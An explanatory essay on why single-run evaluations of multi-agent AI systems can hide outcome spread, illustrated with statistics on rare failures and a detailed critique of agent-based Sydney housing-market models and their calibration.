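# Single-run evaluation of multi-agent AI systems, and what agent-based housing models show about the spread one run hides

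## What one run of a system of interacting agents can show

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers, called agents, follow rules and interact, and their combined actions produce the overall result. Economists use these models to study housing markets, epidemiologists to study infectious disease, and ecologists to study bird populations. In recent years, researchers have also used language models as the agents and let them converse, trade or work on a shared task. Both kinds of system involve chance, so two runs of the same program can produce different results.

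Agent-based modellers usually run a model many times and study all the results, but evaluators of AI agents usually do not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) describes a single run as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports the same habit in tests of systems that search documents before they answer, even though such a system can run different searches for the same query and reach a different answer. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work on simulated societies of language models for relying on single runs, and uses 30. The important question is whether and when reporting one run per configuration, meaning one complete setting of a system, hides a spread of outcomes large enough to change a reader's conclusion.

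### A market of two hundred households

Suppose a program simulates an invented town of 200 households. Each month it picks ten owners and twenty would-be buyers at random. The owners ask 2% more than the average price of last month's sales. A buyer whose borrowing limit covers the asking price pays it, and an owner without a buyer lowers the price until someone can pay. The town's price level results from these sales and isn't set directly by the program. If many of the buyers picked in the first month happen to be high earners, all ten homes sell at the full asking price, and the next month's owners start from a higher average.

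The configuration here is the 200 incomes, the 2% mark-up, the lending rule and the opening prices. For a group of language models, it would be the models, their prompts and roles, and the environment they act in. A run is one execution from the first month to the last, and its trajectory is the path of the average price over those months. An ensemble is a set of runs with the same configuration that differ only in chance events. Ensemble variability is how far apart their trajectories are, and an outlier trajectory is one that ends far from the middle.

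Chance events in a simulation come from a pseudo-random number generator. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview with an application to disease, describes this as a deterministic rule that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that behave like random draws. Rerunning a housing model with the same seed reproduces the run exactly, with the same households coming to market in the same months. Changing the seed produces a new run. The number of runs needed depends on the model's parameters, structure and simulated time span, and the overview gives no general formula for it. Modellers typically add runs until the mean and variance of the result settle.

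The 2% mark-up is a parameter whose value nobody can look up, so it has to be calibrated. Calibration means choosing parameter values that make the model's output match recorded data. A modeller would try mark-ups of 1%, 2% and 3% and keep the one whose prices lie closest to the town's record. In *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022) score each candidate by the squared gap between output and record, divided by the sum of three variances: the error in the observations, the variance of the ensemble, and an allowance for the model's imperfection. A wider ensemble increases the divisor, so more parameter values count as plausible. The record is a single trajectory because the town's history happened only once. A model can match that history closely and still produce runs that diverge after the last recorded month, as the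 Sydney housing models do.

### Where different outcomes come from

Repeated runs of a fixed configuration show how much the results vary by chance. In the town, chance decides who comes to market. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that evaluations of coding agents still vary when the temperature is 0. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, one cause is that computation is spread over many machines, which makes outputs differ even at a fixed temperature. So a seed that exactly reproduces a run of the town may not reproduce a run of a team of language models.

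Results can also vary with small differences in the starting point or the wording of a prompt. Repeating a run doesn't reveal this variation, because every run in the ensemble starts with the same prices or reads the same prompt. Revealing it requires a perturbation, which is a small deliberate change such as raising opening prices by 0.1% or rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Jarmak cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues of 53 tasks, mostly classification, in which changing the prompt's format but not its meaning produced a median accuracy spread of 7.5 percentage points and a maximum of 76. Jarmak cautions that these figures do not establish a rate for agents on long tasks.

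An ensemble of runs at a 2% mark-up doesn't show what would happen at 3%. Finding that out takes sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs, one at a time or together, and measures how the output changes. Changing them together can reveal parameter interaction, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. For example, the mark-up may have little effect when banks lend cautiously but a large effect when they lend freely. The spread across runs can also depend on the parameters. McCulloch and colleagues note that some modellers measure it at one setting and assume it holds elsewhere, and they recommend checking several. Similarly, running a team of AI agents thirty times at one temperature shows an evaluator the spread only at that temperature.

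### Many separate tasks and one long episode

A benchmark score often averages hundreds of tasks, which makes it look like the result of many trials. Jarmak objects that it is still a single run if the agent attempted each task once. How much that matters depends on the tasks. Suppose an agent attempts N separate tasks, and succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ. From run to run, the average score then has variance

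(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

which cannot exceed 1/(4N). With one task the standard deviation, a typical distance from the mean, can reach 50 percentage points. With 500 tasks it is at most about 2.2, because lucky and unlucky results cancel.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools and work with images, reports even smaller spreads. Across three complete runs, the standard deviation was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models did not change. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but for a broad average like this one, a single run comes close to the mean of many.

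The average score can change little between runs even when the results on many tasks change. If each of 500 tasks has even odds of success, two runs will disagree on about 250 of them, while their overall scores will typically differ by around 3 points. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* describes this pattern in web agents. With few tasks, the average varies too. Jarmak saw one coding configuration lead another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks. The configurations differed by 0.300 on one of those tasks, which added 0.060 to the difference in averages, more than the entire lead. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

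Repeating a run also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions. The two variances add up to the total variance, and more runs on the same questions reduce only the prediction noise.

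Steps inside one long episode need not cancel in the way separate tasks do, since each step starts from what the earlier ones left behind. For N results with equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the results are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls towards zero as N grows, but if ρ stays positive, the variance levels off at ρσ² however long the episode lasts.

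The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn for which the contrast can be calculated exactly. It starts with one white and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After n draws, every possible number of white draws from 0 to n is equally likely. Over 1,000 draws, the share of white draws therefore has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the share of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Even a million draws would barely reduce the urn's figure. The correlation ρ is one third here. Yet the white share in each urn settles after a while, because one more ball hardly changes a large total. Someone who watched a single urn settle at 70% white would have no reason to suspect that the next might settle at 20%.

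Feedback can also make outcomes more alike. In the town, owners who find no buyer lower their prices, and if that correction is strong enough, it erases the effect of an early burst of expensive sales. Modellers call a process ergodic when one sufficiently long run yields the same averages as many separate runs. One long run is enough to learn the averages of an ergodic system, but finding out that the system is ergodic takes runs with several seeds.

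Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) produced self-reinforcing feedback among people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 participants over two experiments. Some participants chose songs without any information about others' choices. The rest entered one of eight parallel "worlds", each of which began with zero downloads, and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. A song's market share differed more between these worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. This difference was larger in the second experiment, where the page listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The differences between worlds did not average out despite the large number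 of participants, because later choices depended on earlier ones.

A single AI agent's results can depend on its earlier steps in a similar way. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work in real business software. On an expense reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The study attributes such swings to early differences that compound over many decision points, and found the highest variance on complex tasks that span several applications. Three runs of a task picked as an illustration show that swings this large happen, but give little evidence of how often.

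### Bad runs that never appear

Suppose runs of a configuration are independent and each goes badly with probability p. An evaluator who does one run misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and one who does n runs misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing a bad run, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of runs that go badly | Chance that 1 run misses them | Chance that 10 runs miss them | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
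|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

Nuclear engineers use the same numbers. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) applies Wilks' formula to simulations of a test reactor in Idaho. Under this formula, the largest of 59 results exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, and the 99th percentile requires 299 results. For the 95th percentile, Hallee recommends 153 runs instead, which gives 95% confidence that at least four results exceed it, and uses the fourth largest as the limit. In trials on a known distribution, the largest of 59 results overshot the true percentile by 41% on average, and the fourth largest of 153 by 21%. Estimating how bad the worst runs get therefore requires observing several bad runs, although one is enough to show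 that they occur.

The calculation can also start from a clean record and give the failure rates that could have produced it. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked through business tasks such as correcting contract prices, and 19 of 20 sets of runs ended without damage. For a task with no damage in 8 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true damage rate has an upper limit of 37%. With 16 clean runs, the limit is 21%. The same method applied to one clean run gives a limit of 97.5%.

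Larger samples can also miss possible outcomes. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a program that ordered the steps of a workflow at random had an exact 1 in 70 chance of succeeding, but it failed in all 256 trials. The probability of that is (69/70)²⁵⁶, or about 2.5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, gave an error band of zero width because every resample contained only failures. A Wilson interval, which is calculated from the number of successes and trials, reached 1.48% and so just included the true rate of 1.43%.

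Empty results can be mistaken for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when their tools fail at random, at rates down to 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, all 90 cells, with 50 trials each, contained no failures, close to the roughly 88 empty cells the formula predicts. On a graph, this looks the same as an effect that disappears when failures are rare, and readers can distinguish the two only by checking the number of events in each cell.

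A rare fault that testing misses can still appear in deployment. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of being absent from a 100-run ensemble, but it should occur about ten times in a service that runs the system 100,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this problem for single queries. It estimates the probability that each query will produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates the upper end of those probabilities from 1,000 queries to 100,000. The forecasts held up across several kinds of behaviour, though they can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation queries. For a group of agents in a long episode, estimating even one such probability requires running the whole episode many times.

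## The Sydney housing model and its thousand trajectories

Greater Sydney's housing market has had two notable price corrections since 2000, one around the global financial crisis and one after a peak in 2017. Glavatskiy, Prokopenko and colleagues built an agent-based model to find out what produces such cycles (*Explaining herding and volatility in the cyclical price dynamics of urban housing*, 2020). It contains more than 200,000 household agents, each representing ten real households. They ran it 1,000 times for each of the periods 2006–2009, 2011–2014 and 2016–2019. The price trajectories stayed close together in the first two periods but spread far apart in the third, although the households followed the same rules in all three.

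Each period starts in a census year, because the Australian census supplies the distributions of income, rent and mortgage payments. A household survey supplies the distribution of wealth, and the property data company CoreLogic supplies the real sale prices. The program draws each household's income and savings at random from these distributions, so each run starts with a new population. In the previous section's town, the incomes were part of the configuration. A run covers 56 simulated months. The first 26 let the initial allocation of homes and savings settle, and the other 30 correspond to calendar months, which in the 2016–2019 simulation are July 2016 to December 2018.

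### One month in the model

Each month starts with household budgets. A household's income grows by 0.1% to 0.3%. The household pays tax and either rent or the costs of its own home, spends 60% of its after-tax income and 0.25% of its savings on everything else, and saves the rest. Households that own extra homes collect rent on them.

Households then try to buy, and they do so whenever they can afford to. The program works out three candidate prices for each household and takes the lowest as its bid:

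- P₁ is the price the household would like to pay. It depends on income, mortgage rates and recent price growth.
- P₂ is the price its savings allow, 0.9 × savings / 0.1. The bank lends at most 90% of the price, and the household can put at most 90% of its savings towards the rest, so the limit is nine times its savings.
- P₃ is the price its income allows, 0.4 × income / (0.9 × 0.07). Interest at 7% on a 90% loan can take at most 40% of income, which puts the limit at about 6.3 times a year's income.

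If the lowest price is 60% of P₁ or less, the household stays out of the market that month. The rule represents buyers who would rather wait than buy a home much cheaper than the one they had in mind. A single overseas agent also bids, up to the amount of foreign investment the government has approved.

Each month, owners have a 1% chance of listing each home. The asking price starts from the average price of the ten most similar homes, multiplied by a factor between 1.2 and 2.2. Glavatskiy and colleagues calculate that average from the homes' "quality", meaning their prices before the simulation began. *The impact of social influence in Australian real-estate* (Evans, Glavatskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same rule as using sale prices. Using sale prices would let high prices one month directly raise asking prices the next.

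Two adjustments lower the asking price when the market is slow, but both are weak. If homes have been selling for 90% of their asking prices, new asking prices are about 2.3% lower. A home that has stood unsold for a year is about 2.5% cheaper than a new listing.

Sellers then look for buyers, starting with the most expensive home. When a seller finds a bid above the asking price, the sale has an 80% chance of going through. Unsold homes stay on the market for the next month.

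The program randomizes the households' starting incomes and savings, their individual bidding and pricing factors, which homes come up for sale and which deals fall through. The rest of the program is deterministic.

### How trend-following changes a bid

The price a household would like to pay contains the parameter h, which Glavatskiy and colleagues call the trend-following aptitude. With some of the symbols simplified, the formula is

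P₁ = b × a × Iᵏ × U / (L × m + c − h × g).

In the numerator, I is the household's income, and a and k describe how mortgage payments rise with income in the real data. The factor b ranges from 1.00 to 1.58 across households, and U changes when a household has just sold a home and has cash to spend. In the denominator, L is the loan-to-value ratio (the share of the price that a buyer borrows), m is the mortgage rate, c is the yearly cost of owning a home as a share of its price, and g is the growth of the house price index over the past year.

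The formula's numerator can be read as the amount the household is willing to spend on housing in a year, and L × m + c as the yearly cost of each dollar of house. Subtracting h × g treats part of last year's price growth as a return that offsets this cost. When h is zero, households ignore past price growth. When h is negative, they bid less after prices have risen.

For example, a household might be willing to spend $35,000 a year, with a loan-to-value ratio of 0.8, ownership costs of 3% and price growth of 5%. At a mortgage rate of 5%, the denominator without trend-following is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.07, and the household's desired price is $500,000. With h = 0.65, the denominator drops to 0.07 − 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0375, and the desired price rises to about $933,000.

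| Mortgage rate | P₁ with h = 0 | P₁ with h = 0.1 | P₁ with h = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | $538,000 (× 1.08) | $933,000 (× 1.87) |
| 7.5% | $389,000 | $412,000 (× 1.06) | $609,000 (× 1.57) |

The mortgage rate and h interact. A cut in the rate from 7.5% to 5% raises the desired price by 29% if households ignore the trend, but by 53% if h is 0.65, because h × g is subtracted from a cost that is already smaller when interest rates are low.

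The bid can rise much less than P₁, because savings and income limit it. If the household has savings of $70,000 and a high enough income, its limit is $630,000. At a 5% mortgage rate and h = 0.65, it bids the full $630,000, which is 1.26 times its bid without trend-following. With savings of $60,000, its limit is $540,000, or 58% of the $933,000 it would like to pay, so it doesn't bid at all. With h = 0.1, it would have bid $538,000. Strong trend-following therefore raises the bids of households with ample savings and removes some of the others from the market. Which effect is larger depends on how many households are close to their limits, so the formula alone isn't enough to determine it.

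Glavatskiy and colleagues used quite different values for the three periods. The next table applies the formula to these values, using the midpoint of each period's mortgage rates and the model's ownership costs of 4.2%. It compares the desired price after a 5% rise or fall with the desired price after no change.

| Period | Mortgage rates | Loan-to-value ratio | h | P₁ after 5% growth | P₁ after a 5% fall |
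|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 7.3–9.45% | 72.5% | 0.45 | × 1.28 | × 0.82 |
| 2011–2014 | 5.53–7.79% | 67.5% | −0.10 | × 0.95 | × 1.06 |
| 2016–2019 | 4.95–5.35% | 60% | 0.65 | × 1.80 | × 0.69 |

Households move weakly against the trend in 2011–2014 but follow it strongly in 2016–2019, when their response steepens as growth increases. With the 2016–2019 values, if chance sales make annual growth 6% in one run and 5% in another, P₁ is 19% higher in the faster run. With the 2006–2009 values, it is 6% higher. Sellers' price cuts of two or three per cent would do little to offset a response of the 2016–2019 size. This is one way small chance differences could grow into large ones.

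The formula also breaks down when growth is high enough for h × g to equal the cost of owning. This happens at growth of about 11% a year for 2016–2019 and about 23% for 2006–2009. Just below that level, P₁ becomes very large while the savings and income limits don't change, so the 60% rule would keep almost every resident household from bidding. Glavatskiy and colleagues don't discuss this point or give a rule for growth above it. Runs in which growth came near this level would behave very differently from runs in which it stayed a little lower. This could explain some of the outliers in 2016–2019, but nobody has tested it.

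### Fitting h to one history

To calibrate h, Glavatskiy and colleagues ran the model 64 times for each of a series of values. They took the median price across the 64 trajectories in each month and chose the h that minimized the squared distance between this median and the real price. The results were 0.45 for 2006–2009, −0.10 for 2011–2014 and 0.65 for 2016–2019. All households share the same h, which stays constant within each period.

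They interpret these values as the temperature of the market, which was "heated" before and during the financial crisis, "cooled" during the slow recovery and "super-heated" after 2016. Prices rose in 2011–2014 even though h was slightly negative, so they conclude that financial conditions, not herding, drove that rise. This interpretation depends on the rest of the model being right. The fitted h is whatever value brings the median closest to the record, so it also reflects influences on prices that the model leaves out.

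Glavatskiy and colleagues used 2006–2009 and 2011–2014 to choose one set of values for the other behavioural parameters. They kept those values for 2016–2019, changing only h and the outside data, such as mortgage rates and incomes. But they fitted h to the whole of 2016–2019, including the peak and the decline. Evans and colleagues later noted that a model fitted to every point in a period makes no true predictions about it.

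The fit uses only the ensemble's median trajectory. Two values of h with the same median get the same score, even if one produces runs within 1% of each other and the other produces runs that differ by 30%. The spread in 2016–2019 is therefore a by-product of the fit, and a close match between the median and the record is not evidence that the spread is realistic.

The fit is also less certain when the runs spread widely. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the median of 64 runs has a standard error of about 0.16 times the runs' standard deviation. If prices in a given month have a standard deviation of 2% across runs, the median is typically off by 0.3%. If the standard deviation is 10%, the median is typically off by 1.6%, and neighbouring values of h become harder to tell apart.

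A deeper problem with fitting a median to a single history is that it treats the real course of prices as a typical outcome of Sydney's market. If chance could have taken the market in many directions, the recorded history may have been unusual, and the h that places it in the middle of the ensemble would then be wrong. The scoring method of McCulloch and colleagues partly allows for this, whereas a least-squares fit to the median always returns one best value.

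### Two narrow ensembles and a wide one

With h fixed, Glavatskiy and colleagues ran the full 1,000 trajectories for each period, and each set formed a narrow band. In 2006–2009, every trajectory rose and then fell. The cycle was about as tall and as long as the real one but came slightly early. In 2011–2014, the trajectories showed low, steady growth, which matched the real market except for its short dip in 2012.

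Runs that stay within a narrow band might be copies of one another with slightly different starting prices. To rule this out, Glavatskiy and colleagues plotted each run's final price against its first price. They found little correlation for 2006–2009 or 2011–2014, and concluded that each run follows its own course. The result also indicates that a run that starts a little high doesn't stay high, whereas an early lead in Pólya's urn tends to last. Something in these two configurations pulls the runs back together, and the weak response of bids to the trend in 2011–2014 is consistent with that.

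The 2016–2019 trajectories spread over a broad range, with what Glavatskiy and colleagues call an abundance of outliers. The average trajectory still follows the real market well. It grows strongly, levels off in mid-2017 and declines slowly until the end of 2018. Individual runs need not follow this path. Averaging runs that peak early with runs that peak late gives a lower, flatter peak than either has, and outliers above and below the average can cancel. The average can therefore match the record closely even if most individual runs are far from both.

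Glavatskiy and colleagues show the width of the ensembles in graphs and describe it as low or high, but they don't report a standard deviation or a percentile range. The contrast between the periods is clear enough without one. Their next experiment compares spreads under altered conditions, and those results are harder to judge without a number.

### The alternative histories

The 2016–2019 configuration differs from the 2011–2014 one in many ways. To find out which differences widen the ensemble, Glavatskiy and colleagues simulated "alternative histories", in which they kept the 2016–2019 data but replaced one input at a time with its 2011–2014 value. In this form of sensitivity analysis, they measured the spread of the runs as well as their average.

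Replacing the number of households, the stock of homes, the initial price level, the distributions of wealth and income or the amount of overseas investment changed the course of prices but did little to narrow the spread between runs. The mortgage rate and the propensity to borrow, which is the relationship between income and mortgage size, had more effect on the spread. The paper attributes the wide spread to a high h combined with either low mortgage rates or a high propensity to borrow.

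This conclusion conflicts with another result in the same passage. Both combinations include a high h, so lowering h should eliminate both and narrow the ensemble. Yet Glavatskiy and colleagues report that lowering h alone did not reduce the spread, which fell only when they also changed some of the financial conditions.

The text cites the calibration graphs for this evidence, but the alternative histories are in the next figure of the supplementary material. According to its caption, all four panels use h = 0.20 instead of the calibrated 0.65. One panel keeps all the other 2016–2019 inputs, so it shows the effect of lowering h alone. The others also use the 2011–2014 price level, propensity to borrow or mortgage rates. The following table combines these settings with the results in the text. The two rows with h = 0.65 and one older input follow from the claim that either combination is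 enough to produce a wide spread.

| h | Mortgage rates | Propensity to borrow | Spread of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2016–2019 (low) | 2016–2019 (high) | Wide |
| 0.65 | 2011–2014 | 2016–2019 (high) | Wide |
| 0.65 | 2016–2019 (low) | 2011–2014 | Wide |
| 0.20 | 2016–2019 (low) | 2016–2019 (high) | Wide |
| 0.20 | 2011–2014 | 2016–2019 (high) | Reduced |
| 0.20 | 2016–2019 (low) | 2011–2014 | Reduced |
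| 0.65 | 2011–2014 | 2011–2014 | Not reported |
| 0.20 | 2011–2014 | 2011–2014 | Not reported |

All six reported results fit a simple rule. The ensemble is wide when at least two of three conditions hold: a high h, low mortgage rates and a high propensity to borrow. The explanation in the preprint would then be incomplete rather than wrong, because it leaves out the pair that doesn't involve h (low mortgage rates and a high propensity to borrow). Of the two narrow periods, 2006–2009 had a fairly high h, but mortgage rates were also high and the propensity to borrow was well below its 2016–2019 level. In 2011–2014, none of the conditions held.

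Six results and two loosely matching periods can't establish such a rule, and the periods also differ in other inputs. Alternatively, an h of 0.20 may not be low enough. The calibrated value for 2011–2014 was −0.10, and a lower h might have narrowed the ensemble without any other change. Running all eight combinations at several values of h, and reporting the spread of each as a number, would distinguish between these explanations.

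The bid formula gives reason to doubt that the strength of trend-following alone determines the width of the ensemble. With the 2016–2019 data and h = 0.20, price growth of 5% raises P₁ by only 16%. With the 2006–2009 values, it raises P₁ by 28%, yet the 2006–2009 ensemble was narrow while the one with h = 0.20 was reportedly wide.

Mortgage rates and borrowing also affect the level of bids, whatever the trend. At the midpoint rates, moving from the 2011–2014 mortgage rates to those of 2016–2019 raises P₁ by about 12% when prices are flat. The propensity to borrow has a larger effect. For a household with a monthly income of $8,000, the 2016–2019 values of a and k make P₁ about 67% higher than the 2011–2014 values do. They also widen the gap between rich and poor buyers, since ten times the income multiplies the desired price by 6.3 instead of 5.6. Glavatskiy and colleagues stress that borrowing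 varies most among households with high incomes. A few wealthy bidders who happen to enter in the same month could therefore strongly affect that month's average price, though the alternative histories don't isolate this mechanism.

Such large changes in demand make the spreads harder to compare. Replacing the propensity to borrow with its 2011–2014 value lowers the desired price of that $8,000 household by 40%, which could lower simulated prices overall. If every trajectory fell by 40%, the distance between them in dollars would also fall by 40%, even though they still differed by the same percentage. On a graph in dollars, this would look the same as a real convergence of the runs. Dividing the standard deviation by the average price would remove this effect.

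*SN Business & Economics* published the study in May 2021 under the same title. In the abstract, Glavatskiy, Prokopenko and colleagues (2021) relate the rise in price variability to trend-following combined with a "collective propensity to borrow". Neither this abstract nor the preprint's mentions mortgage rates. The published abstract no longer describes the herding as rational, and it presents the households' rules as consistent with bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information and attention. This changes the economic interpretation of h but not the question of what widened the ensemble.

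### Spread between runs and volatility in one history

Glavatskiy and colleagues regard the wide spread of simulated trajectories as a success of the model. Sydney's monthly average prices became much more variable just before the market turned, and the researchers write that the spread "reflects the large variability in the actual market". They consider this behaviour novel because the model had shown nothing similar in the periods used to set its other parameters.

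The variability in the real record is how much prices moved from month to month in a single history, while the variability in the ensemble is how far apart many possible histories lie in the same month. Either can be large when the other is small. If every run grew smoothly at its own constant rate of between −10% and 10% a year, any single history would look calm, but the ensemble would spread widely. If every run instead followed the same trend with an independent random error of 5% each month, any single history would look turbulent, but the runs would not drift apart.

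Smoothing makes it even harder to compare the spread between runs with the real market's variability. Glavatskiy and colleagues present the ensembles as yearly moving averages, which removes seasonal changes. Averaging over 12 months also divides independent monthly errors by √12, or about 3.5, so the 5% errors in the turbulent market would shrink to 1.4%. Any spread that remains after smoothing consists mostly of lasting differences between runs. But the increase in variability they describe in the real market was in monthly prices, where short-lived fluctuations are not averaged out.

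The size of the simulated market also affects its variability. If the model has about as many homes as households, roughly 2,000 new listings appear in a month, a tenth of the number at full scale. An average over a tenth as many sales has a random error about √10, or 3.2, times as large, so the simulated market could vary more than the real one even without herding. All three ensembles used the same scale, so scale can't explain why the 2016–2019 ensemble was wider than the other two, but it matters when the width is compared with real prices.

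The comparison would be justified if the market were ergodic, because volatility over a long enough history would then be a fair guide to the spread between runs. But a thirty-month period with a boom, a peak and a decline is too short and too changeable to assume that. A weaker argument is more plausible. Strong trend-following amplifies chance events, which could make one market swing more from month to month and also drive separate runs apart. The two kinds of variability would then tend to increase together, even if their sizes didn't match.

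Researchers could test this argument directly by measuring the month-to-month volatility of each of the 1,000 trajectories before smoothing and comparing it with that of the real market. For 2006–2009, Glavatskiy and colleagues report that volatility within each trajectory and variability between trajectories were both small. For 2016–2019, they describe only the variability between trajectories. A wide spread between trajectories doesn't show that the model reproduces the turbulence that preceded the peak, though it may well do so.

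### What a single trajectory would have concealed

Glavatskiy and colleagues ran the model 64 times for each value of h they tried and 1,000 times for each period, and they plotted all the trajectories alongside the median. We can therefore say how much a single run would have revealed.

Any of the 1,000 trajectories would have shown the rise and fall of 2006–2009 or the slow growth of 2011–2014, so one run would have been nearly enough for those periods. But a researcher with only one run could not have known from it that it was typical.

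A single run for 2016–2019 could have landed close to the real history or far from it, so two researchers with one run each might have reached opposite verdicts on the same model's accuracy. Comparing configurations with one run each would have been just as unreliable. If final prices were roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, two runs of the same configuration would differ by about 11% on average. Someone who ran the market once with low mortgage rates and once with high ones could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of the rates.

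Glavatskiy and colleagues wanted to know which conditions make the runs diverge. They couldn't have addressed this with one run of each alternative history, because a single trajectory has no spread to measure.

Repeating only the earlier configurations would also have been misleading. A modeller who ran 2011–2014 many times would have found the runs nearly alike, and might have decided that one run was enough for 2016–2019. But with the new value of h and the newer financial data, the runs diverged, even though the program, the rules of behaviour and all the other internal parameters were the same.

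## The spatial Sydney model and the limits of a best fit

In the first Sydney model, all households search one citywide market, and the calibration uses every month of each period. In a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Economic Interaction and Coordination*, Evans and colleagues divided Greater Sydney into its 38 local government areas, tuned two new parameters alongside the trend-following aptitude h, and held back the last twelve months of each period for testing. Their model matches recorded prices well, but for two of the three periods, its fitted values of h imply very different buyers from those in the earlier model.

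### Thirty-eight areas and three parameters

The model treats the city as a network of areas. Two areas are linked if they share a border, with one extra link for the Harbour Bridge. The distance between two areas is the fewest links between them. Each area has its own incomes and recent sale prices, and sellers base their asking prices on similar homes in the same area.

The parameter α controls the share of listings that buyers see. A first-time buyer sees a given listing with probability

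α × (1 − d / D)²,

where d is the distance to the listing and D is the distance to the farthest area. With α = 0.28, the buyer sees 28% of the homes for sale in their own area and 7% of those halfway to the farthest one. Investors see the same share everywhere.

The parameter β, the "fear of missing out", changes how often owners sell. The 1% monthly chance of listing a home becomes

1% × (1 + β × (f / f̄ − 1)),

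where f is the share of the area's homes currently for sale and f̄ is the average of that share over all areas. Evans and colleagues treat a low f as a sign that homes are selling quickly. If β is negative, owners in such an area hurry to list. With β = −2.73 and 20% fewer listings than average, the monthly chance rises to about 1.5%.

Evans and colleagues fitted the three parameters to the first 36 months of 2006–2010 and 2011–2015 and the first 30 months of 2016–2019. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. Each search took 2,000 steps.

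Evans and colleagues also changed the measure of error, or loss, from the squared error used in the earlier calibration to dynamic time warping. Under squared error, a flat line can score better than a simulated boom that arrives two months late, because the late boom is penalised twice, at the real peak and at its own. Dynamic time warping pairs each simulated month with a real month that may be slightly earlier or later, and they added a penalty for such shifts. At each calibration step, they averaged the loss over several runs. They then ran 100 simulations of each period using the best values they had found.

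### Different buyers behind the same prices

The next table compares the fitted values. Its last two columns apply each model's bid formula to a year of 5% price growth, using the midpoint of the mortgage rates and ownership costs of 4.2%.

| Period from | h, earlier model | h, spatial model | β | α | Desired price, earlier model | Desired price, spatial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.08 | 0.28 | × 1.28 | × 0.76 |
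| 2011 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −1.03 | 0.59 | × 0.95 | × 0.95 |
| 2016 | 0.65 | −0.005 | −2.73 | 0.24 | × 1.80 | × 1.00 |

The models agree only for the period from 2011. After 2016, the spatial model's buyers almost ignore the past year's growth instead of chasing it, and Evans and colleagues find the social influence among sellers. They suggest that the strongly negative β may indicate a cascading sell-off, but the formula offers little support for this. The term f / f̄ − 1 averages to zero across the 38 areas, so β raises the chance of listing in some areas and lowers it in others, with little direct effect on the whole city. A negative β also adds listings where few homes are for sale, which pulls those areas back towards the average.

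Besides the map, the two calibrations differ in their data: the spatial model tracks median prices rather than averages, and it fits different months. The change in the loss may matter more. The earlier calibration ignored the spread of the runs, whereas the new one averages the loss over runs, which penalises spread. With squared error, for example, the average loss equals the squared distance between the mean run and the record, plus the variance of the runs. Time warping doesn't follow this formula exactly, but widely scattered runs should still score badly. If a high h makes runs diverge, as Glavatskiy and colleagues concluded, the new calibration would tend to avoid it even where the middle of the ensemble matched the record. This could explain part of the drop in h from 0.65 to nearly zero, though nobody has tested it.

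Different parameter values can fit equally well, even with the same model and loss. In the bid formula, past growth affects only the denominator, which is the yearly cost of owning minus h times growth. Suppose prices grow at a steady 5% a year. Households with a yearly cost of 7% and no trend-following (h = 0) have a denominator of 0.07. So do households with a cost of 8% and h = 0.2, because 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. Both groups make the same bids while growth stays at 5%, so a modeller can't tell from those years' price data which group is real. If prices then fall by 5% in a year, the denominators become 0.07 and 0.09, and the trend-followers bid 22% less than the others.

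A parameter is identifiable if the data can single out its value. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, warn that when a model's parameters are not identifiable, fitting them together often leaves their values very uncertain. Economists knew the problem well from their standard models, but according to *On the parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models* (2016), nobody had studied it systematically in agent-based ones.

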